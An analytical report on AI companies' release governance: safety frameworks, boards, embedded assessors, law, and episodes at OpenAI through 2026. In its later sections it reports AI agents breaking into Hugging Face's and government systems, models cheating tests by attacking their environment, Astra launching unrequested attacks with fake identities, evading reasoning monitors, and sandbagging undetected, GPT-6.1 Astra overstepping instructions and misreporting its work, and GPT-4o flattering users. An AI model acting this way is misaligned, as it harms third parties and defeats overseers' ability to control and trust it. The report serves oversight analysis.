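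The companies also do most of the testing. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still ran much of it in-house in November 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, defined as an intention to set up internal and external oversight, among the features these developers' policies share. The policies differ in who the overseers are and what they can see.

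### OpenAI's chain of advice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas where OpenAI thinks a model could cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. When a new model might cross a threshold in one of them, staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each one, and how well that protection works.

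The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then advises the chief executive or their delegate, who makes the final decision and can reject the advice.

When the group assesses safeguards under the framework, it can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. In the release case, the safety team's memo left out a short delay for more tests, which is an example of the second answer, and a release without the ability to run code, which is an example of the third. A chief executive who knew the framework would at least have known to ask about these options.

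OpenAI also tells the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This discourages a team from asking for three months when two days would be enough. But a group that takes the instruction seriously may also drop disruptive options before they reach the chief executive, who might have chosen some of them.

The group probably has most control over the first question, whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a crossing, but the group then makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. If it finds that the model has not crossed the threshold, it can recommend taking no further action. The chief executive could reopen the question but has little reason to after a reassuring answer. A finding that the model has crossed the threshold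 will get much closer attention, because it may delay a launch.

Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes the final decision when necessary. A member who wants another term has reason to anticipate what the chief executive will accept, as the British officials did with their ministers.

Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. Safety staff therefore can't block a launch by never finishing a report, and an executive who wants to launch can go ahead before the advice arrives.

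### How firm the release rule is

OpenAI's framework says the company will not deploy a model with High capability, the lower of its two thresholds, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This apparent default against release depends on leadership's judgment, because leadership is also responsible for "accepting any residual risks". The person who wants to launch may therefore be the one who decides how much risk remains and whether it is acceptable. The chief executive can disagree with the advisory group if it says the safeguards fall short.

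OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that its own change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under a rule like this, a company's obligations can depend on evidence about its rivals. A product team has more reason than a safety team to collect that evidence, so a chief executive who hears from only one of them may get a one-sided view of what intruders can already do.

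The 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards required at the higher threshold, called Critical. It required OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached this threshold until it had specified them, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before that happened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold.

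OpenAI was therefore working out the safeguards when it already knew which model would need them, so it lost much of the benefit of fixing a threshold in advance. In OpenAI's defence, nobody could have listed in April 2025 all the safeguards such a model would need, and a standard written too early might have been vague or wrong. The company could still have settled in advance who would write the standard and who would have to agree to it.

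### What the board no longer receives automatically

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) adopted that December, gave the final decision to the same person but differed in what went to the board.

| Question | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | The Preparedness team | OpenAI staff, with no team named |
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | The Safety Advisory Group |
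| Who can reject the advice? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who picks the advisers? | Leadership, after consulting the board | Leadership |
| When must OpenAI hold a model back? | If the risk after safeguards is above "medium" | If a High-capability model lacks sufficient safeguards |
| What does the board get? | A monthly report and a copy of each case that goes to leadership | Visibility into processes, and reports its committee asks for |
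| Who checks the tests? | Independent auditors, at intervals the advisory group sets or on request from leadership or the board | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available |

Under the 2023 rules, the Preparedness team wrote a monthly report on the models' risks and sent it to the advisory group, leadership and the board. When the group's chair forwarded a case to leadership for a decision, the board received the case too. The document said directors would get the papers they needed without asking.

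The 2025 version drops these promises. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports "from OpenAI Leadership", so directors who doubt a decision ask the people who made it for the evidence. The board can still reverse decisions, so its formal authority has not changed, but its real authority probably fell because directors, like Moore before Challenger's launch, need some sign that something is wrong before they can ask about it.

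The change may have been smaller in practice than on paper. The monthly report was a summary, so it could have omitted the 30 per cent technique in the release case, as the slide did. The advisory group's chair or leadership could also have made the reports less frequent. And "visibility into processes" might include regular papers that the framework doesn't mention.

OpenAI also had a reason to change its methods. It said it was releasing models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up. A whole board that received papers on every model might have read few of them, and a committee with one job can specialise. But OpenAI could have set up the committee and still sent it the testers' reports.

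Any OpenAI employee can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, though the company may limit highly sensitive information. A tester can therefore check whether the summary still includes her findings, and raise a concern if it doesn't.

### Whether the committee approves releases

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the "go/no-go" decision on a release and does not need the Safety and Security Committee's approval. The committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch report on an earlier OpenAI announcement, describes a stronger role for the committee, with the power to delay a release itself until the model meets safety criteria.

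The committee's power grew in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring. Under the Delaware terms, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee is therefore more than an adviser, but these documents do not require its consent for a release.

Suppose a company plans 20 releases in a year and its committee has time to study five. The committee would object to four of the 20 if it studied them all. If releases go ahead unless the committee stops them, and it picks its five at random, it will on average catch one of the four, and the other three will go ahead. If every release needs the committee's approval, and it refuses to approve any it hasn't studied, those three will be held back, but so will 12 that it would have approved. If it instead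 approves the other 15 without studying them, the same releases will go ahead under both rules.

An approval rule would still change who has to speak first. Staff who want a launch would have to bring their evidence to the committee. If the committee only has the power to stop a launch, somebody has to warn it, and the model is released if nobody does. The night before Challenger's launch showed that this difference can have serious consequences.

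The warning must also come in time. A committee that learns of a problem after customers have started to use a model can still act, but acting is much more disruptive by then. California's agreement with OpenAI helps by letting the committee's chair attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information the board gets, so the chair is more likely to know that a release is coming. But the board's safety information still comes mostly from management.

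### The rules OpenAI added in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its older framework "remains the foundation".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to smaller disasters than the older document does. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the older document defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that might help intruders do $5 billion of damage to a company's network would fall under the new framework, although that harm is far below the older document's threshold.

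Under the newer framework, OpenAI must not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. OpenAI must write down why it accepts the remaining risk and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available, outside experts. A director who read this justification would know which developments should make her ask about the risk again, even if she didn't understand the tests.

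OpenAI also says that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. This puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is less capable. The engineers at Thiokol faced the opposite burden. But crossing a threshold only means that the model needs stronger safeguards, and the debate is then about whether those are good enough.

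The newer framework refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on a deployment. It adds that the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, also oversees these risks for EU purposes. A parent company usually appoints its subsidiary's directors, so they may find it hard to resist a launch that the parent wants.

Material changes to the governance framework go to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's legal department manages the changes and determines which ones the framework needs, so the department has some control over the agenda. But the advisory group and several senior managers, including the head of preparedness, can also propose amendments.

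OpenAI then extended its checks to earlier stages of a model's development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

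By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before it moved from research to employee use and another before public release. Early reviews can weaken the effect of deadlines. If the safety team in the release case had reported the step-by-step technique before employees began to use the model, the company could have run 300 more tests without changing the launch date.

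Several reviews can also miss a problem when each relies on the last, as happened at NASA. By the final review, employees have worked with the model for weeks and the company has probably planned its launch. A reviewer who raises an old doubt then has to explain why earlier reviewers let it pass. Reviewers need the original evidence as well as the previous review's conclusion.

According to the November post, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The 2025 framework had the group review every deployment within its scope. A blog post doesn't replace a framework, and the looser wording may only reflect the many new decisions about training and internal use, which the group could hardly review one by one. But if it also applies to public releases, whoever decides which cases go to the group has gained considerable control over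 those releases.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model could go ahead. If they approved it after a full capability report, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors.

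Under that rule, directors would see the report itself, with the objections, while they could still act, though they would not get a vote on each release. In the release case, the chief executive would have had to send the committee a document containing the 30 per cent figure, provided the safety team had included it. Anthropic also planned in its policy to send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member, so that the officer could not be the only judge of them.

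Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes risk reports, including the one that METR reviewed that month. A report on the whole company's risks can cover dangers that no single release raises, such as the use of AI to speed up research. If it appears on a schedule separate from releases, staff also can't time it to leave directors only two weeks to think. But a new model may come out between reports, and directors would then need a separate document on it or have to judge it by evidence about its predecessor.

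Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level goes on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate.

| Question | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Google DeepMind, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who can say no to a release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
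| What if nobody approves? | A model that needs stronger safeguards stays unreleased | A model at a critical level stays off general release |
| Who sees the evidence before release? | The two decision-makers, then the board and the trust | The governance body |

At Google, a council must agree before such a model is released, so its members have more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group, which can only advise. But the council's members may not be independent. The February 2025 version of Google's framework named internal councils as examples of such bodies, and people who work for a company may share its hopes for a launch.

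### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it with what he called "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI said in a post that outsiders would assess safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

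On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first four assessors, all organisations that study AI safety: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out their terms in detail.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it can interview |
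| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will get material that outside testers seldom see, including training data, unreleased models and internal monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has agreed to open up. Apollo is sending six people for four months. By comparison, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*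 (2026). They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

But assessors don't have the same access as employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company often approves individual members of the assessors' teams.

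The approved list limits what the assessors can discover by accident. Von Arx notes that employees tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed. In the release case, an assessor could read the whole log and still not learn that the team stopped testing the new technique because it ran out of time. A tester might mention this over lunch, but probably not if she had to tell her employer first.

Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks the firings, fair or not, may discourage others from speaking to assessors.

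OpenAI replies that there are no agreed standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally.

That procedure gives readers some protection because, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic, they will at least know where something is missing. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

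The first assessments cover little of how OpenAI decides on releases. They focus on training and on models that employees use, and Mowshowitz notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. With that information, an assessor could compare the staff's findings with the recommendation, and the recommendation with the decision, and begin to tell whether the staff had informed the chief executive or steered her.

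For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public one once the developers had approved which non-public information it could disclose. It plans to repeat this periodically, whether or not a release is coming. A private report could be very useful to a board, but only if the managers who receive it pass it on or METR can send it to the directors itself.

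### What the law requires

Much of this is voluntary, but governments have started to require some of it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet this requirement, so its promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk now has some legal force. But OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable, so a court could more easily catch the company skipping a step it had described than making a poor judgement.

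The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must send the regulator a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Under the code, companies should assign oversight of these risks to a board committee or similar body, which is why the Irish directors appear in OpenAI's framework.

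OpenAI says it will consider at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if, for example, a more capable model is due in less than a month. The company therefore partly decides when a regulator that relies on these reports learns about changes.

Illinois will add an audit requirement in 2028. Until then, the nearest American equivalent is the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's claim that its embedded assessments help meet its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. So the company chose the assessors, agreed the scope with them and then counted their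 work towards its commitment. An auditor hired by the board and reporting to it would be a stronger check on management.

Governments can also get evidence that a company would prefer to withhold. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The allegations are unproven, but if the case proceeds, the court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that no assessor has seen. This would probably happen long after the decisions the documents concern.

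### Routes to the board that bypass management

California's law is one of the few rules that require companies to pass employees' warnings to directors. Large developers must let employees report serious dangers anonymously and share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

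The company still runs the anonymous reporting channel, so directors depend on whoever collects the reports. But a manager who left out a report would be breaking the law, whereas the managers at Marshall who didn't mention Thiokol's objection thought they were following the rules. The channel also helps only when an employee recognises a danger and is willing to report it. Rodney Rocha might have used an anonymous channel to ask for photographs of Columbia's wing, but Roger Boisjoly might not have used one, because he thought he had done all he could.

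Outside assessments reach directors less reliably. Directors can read what Apollo publishes, but OpenAI will have had a chance to ask for redactions first. Directors can ask for the full version, and the committee's powers should make it hard for executives to refuse. The regulator in Brussels gets its report from the company, and the Irish directors presumably do too.

Quarterly reports are also too slow for many releases. If a tester in the release case reported the missing evidence on the day the chief executive got the memo, the directors might not hear of it until more than two months after the model's release. A company could fix this by sending any report about an unreleased model to the board committee within a day and letting the committee telephone the people who ran the tests.

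## What release decisions at AI companies show

Before OpenAI's directors had a safety committee, the company shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, that was meant to review powerful models before customers could use them. People involved have since disagreed about which models it reviewed and what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors.

Outsiders can't watch a release decision, so they have to rely on company documents, sworn testimony and what employees tell reporters. A company can leave embarrassing facts out of its documents. Witnesses risk a penalty for lying, but they may misremember or want to justify themselves. An anonymous source may be the only person willing to describe what happened, but readers can't judge that person's motives.

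### Models that skipped the joint safety board

Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's account in *The Optimist* (2025) is based partly on interviews with people she doesn't name. She writes that in late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

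Microsoft had also tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, a director heard about this from an employee in the office, after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied that it had used any OpenAI model. After investigating, it confirmed that it had, and that the joint board had approved the test only afterwards. Microsoft's admission makes this the best-supported part of the story, since Microsoft had the most reason to deny it.

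The evidence about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, is weaker. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought the model didn't need to go to the joint board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Altman may have misled her or misunderstood a lawyer. Either way, if she had not asked, the model could have gone unreviewed because of his remark.

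Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. She said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board later, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their reply explains why nobody thought the release needed the board's attention, but it doesn't contradict Toner. The directors would probably have approved ChatGPT anyway, since hardly anyone expected it to attract so many users.

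In these episodes, the directors depended on Altman much as the chief executive in the release case depends on her safety team. They found out that something was missing only when Toner asked for documents and an employee spoke to a director by chance.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had also supplied much of the evidence. In October 2025, he testified about how he had done so in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

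Sutskever had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to the three independent directors in a self-deleting message. He didn't show it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he had believed what she told him and hadn't checked some of it with the people concerned, and that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

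The directors were therefore reading messages that Sutskever had chosen from a set Murati had already chosen. But they also had their own complaints, including those about the joint safety board, and some directors spoke to Murati directly. She said in March 2024 that she had told the directors only what she had already told Altman, and that answering their questions didn't mean she had supported his dismissal.

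The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI. It found, according to a summary the company published in March 2024, that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. It also noted that the directors hadn't made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. Altman said he should have handled a dispute with one former director with more grace. OpenAI didn't publish the full review, so readers have only the company's account of findings that largely favoured its chief executive.

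Sutskever kept the memo from Altman, so the directors decided without hearing Altman's answers. If those answers would have changed their minds, Sutskever steered them by withholding the memo, but nobody can tell whether they would have. Even after hearing him, the directors might have dismissed Altman, with a better explanation to give the staff.

Within three days of the OpenAI board dismissing Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to Altman's return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

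Weber observed that people can be indispensable without having power. OpenAI's employees had power because they could all leave at once and had somewhere to go. The directors had also made it hard to win the employees over because, according to Hagey, they felt unable to describe their most detailed evidence without revealing that it came from Murati. Evidence that persuades a board in private may be of little use when other people also have to accept the decision.

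### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. Its anonymous sources said OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team, also unnamed, told the paper that the team had completed the tests under pressure and would not want to do it that way again. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

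These accounts agree that the testers were short of time but disagree about whether this made the tests worse. A later dispute doesn't settle the question. In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the project, that further analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI defended its process and the decision to release. In its August technical report, the company had rated the model's persuasiveness at the bottom of the "medium" range. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a medium-risk model, so a slower test with that result would not have stopped the launch.

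The person who sets a launch date can influence the evidence by limiting the time for testing. An executive who wants to launch may not need to overrule a warning if staff have no time to find grounds for one. GPT-4o's early launch date left testers little time to do their work. In the release case, it was the chief executive who ran short of time, because a memo came too late for him to check the safety team's work.

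In 2025, The Decoder noted similar claims that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. It quoted Johannes Heidecke, an OpenAI safety executive, who said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation may have helped, since a computer can run many tests overnight that once took weeks, but it saves time mainly on tests that somebody has already designed. The testers in the release case found the step-by-step technique late, and automation would have helped them only after they had thought of it.

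### The update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Its later review of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about what the company knew before the release.

The model had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who had been given it by OpenAI seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and did not specifically identify flattery, which none of OpenAI's release tests measured. OpenAI relied on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

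The New York Times reported in November 2025, citing employees, that the version OpenAI chose had won the user test because people who tried it were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that this version was too eager to please. OpenAI's review supports the main point, that the company was warned but gave the user figures more weight, although it doesn't name who made the decision.

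The figures could not have shown whether the testers' concern was justified. People often enjoy flattery, so a model that flatters them may do well in a test of whether they like it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and about 18 of the 90 sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 31 per cent chance of being flawed (8 in 26). If users like flawed updates as often as sound ones, good user figures do not change that chance. It would have been sensible to delay the update for a few days and find out what was bothering the testers.

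OpenAI described the choice as whether to *withhold* the update despite good results. The testers therefore had to justify a delay, as Thiokol's engineers had, and like Roger Boisjoly they could not quantify their concern. A vague warning from people who know the product well can be better evidence than a precise measure of something else, but it is harder to defend in a meeting. OpenAI promised to let such warnings block future releases, to test for flattery, and to explicitly approve each new model's behaviour.

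A rule like this gives testers more power, which they could use well or badly. A tester who dislikes a launch for some other reason could say that a model feels off. The company could ask several testers for their impressions separately, before any of them sees the user figures, and keep a record of how often their unease turned out to be justified.

### From "cannot rule out" to a restricted release

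OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's own posts.

| Date | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Its research systems needed stronger protection | Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
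| 7 August | It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | Astra had reached the Critical level, and its safeguards were good enough | Announced a release with limits on advanced cybersecurity work |
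| 3 September | | Released the model |

OpenAI responded quickly to the first warning, without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. The response brought "great cost and delays" to research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

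Business Today reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. This made stopping the default, so researchers had to show that their work was secure before they could continue, and safety staff didn't have to win a new argument about each run.

The evidence could have supported a less cautious conclusion. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware in tests by the outside company Irregular, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours. The experts watching then realised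 that this version lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to try the official version, which it broke into after another 12 hours.

OpenAI defines the Critical level partly by whether a model can attack "many" hardened systems without human help. It gave more weight to its own experts' results than to Irregular's, and so took on stricter requirements. A team that wanted a quick launch could have cited Irregular's result to argue that Astra did not reach that level.

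The scoring of one biology test also favoured caution. Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below the expert score of 80 per cent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But the model had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. The company used the higher figure, reasoning that a refusal can hide what a model knows.

In the same document, OpenAI changed its tests for the more serious biological threshold. It retired two tests and added three, with passing scores that it called preliminary. The change doesn't seem to have affected the result, since Astra stayed below the threshold on all the new tests and far below it on the two retired ones. OpenAI also says it had begun to replace the retired tests before it started testing Astra, which makes it less likely that it changed them to suit Astra's results.

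An internal report on the safeguards informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the decision by OpenAI's leadership that Astra was ready for release. OpenAI published only a summary of that report, leaving out details that might help attackers, and didn't publish the recommendation. Outsiders therefore don't know which options the group offered, whether any member objected, or what the leaders asked before they agreed.

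OpenAI's leaders had an option between releasing Astra in full and not releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features at first. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack in one of OpenAI's evaluations. With the special access meant for people who defend computer systems, it completed 92 per cent. If the only options had been a full release or no release, the leaders would have had to give everyone those abilities or deny them to defenders too.

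OpenAI used this kind of option again in November, when it released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### Two tests of the same model

OpenAI presented Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. It reported that Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of attempts and Astra in none.

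Less than four weeks after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute published a test with a different result. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which might make the result less alarming. But the institute's Robert Kirk remained concerned because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

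Both results can be accurate, because a model may have learned to behave well in the situations that one set of tests covers and still misbehave in others. The choice of tests could have changed the decision, as in the release case.

OpenAI did publish some unwelcome findings. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it can better control the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere. That warning would have been most useful to the leadership before the release, and outsiders can't tell whether the advisory group gave it to them then.

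### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the Wall Street Journal and in a statement to other media.

The new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. According to reporter.gr's Greek account of the interview, *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, it also went beyond its instructions without asking and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It was better at finishing long tasks and at writing. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up lazily when it meets obstacles. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety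 concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes her as saying that the model had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

Jain spoke publicly about the decision, but she may not have made it. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the reports attribute this one only to the company. It isn't clear whether Jain's team recommended the cancellation, whether the Safety Advisory Group considered it, or whether anyone proposed a restricted release instead. Without the tests, though, OpenAI would probably have released the model in October, since it had planned to and the model was more capable than its predecessor.

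Public pressure is another possible explanation for OpenAI's decision to cancel the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also got into government websites, and Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* places the decision in that context. Another embarrassing incident would have been very damaging. Some people suspected that OpenAI was cancelling the model to make its technology look powerful. Jackson expects such claims but points out that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and that cancelling a model the day before a developer conference was bound to hurt the company.

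The cancellation did less commercial harm than it might have. The next day, OpenAI introduced a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as intelligent as Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI therefore lost one version of its best model and went seven weeks without a replacement. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company had also just stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after another security incident. That pause may have made it harder to repair GPT-6.1 in time.

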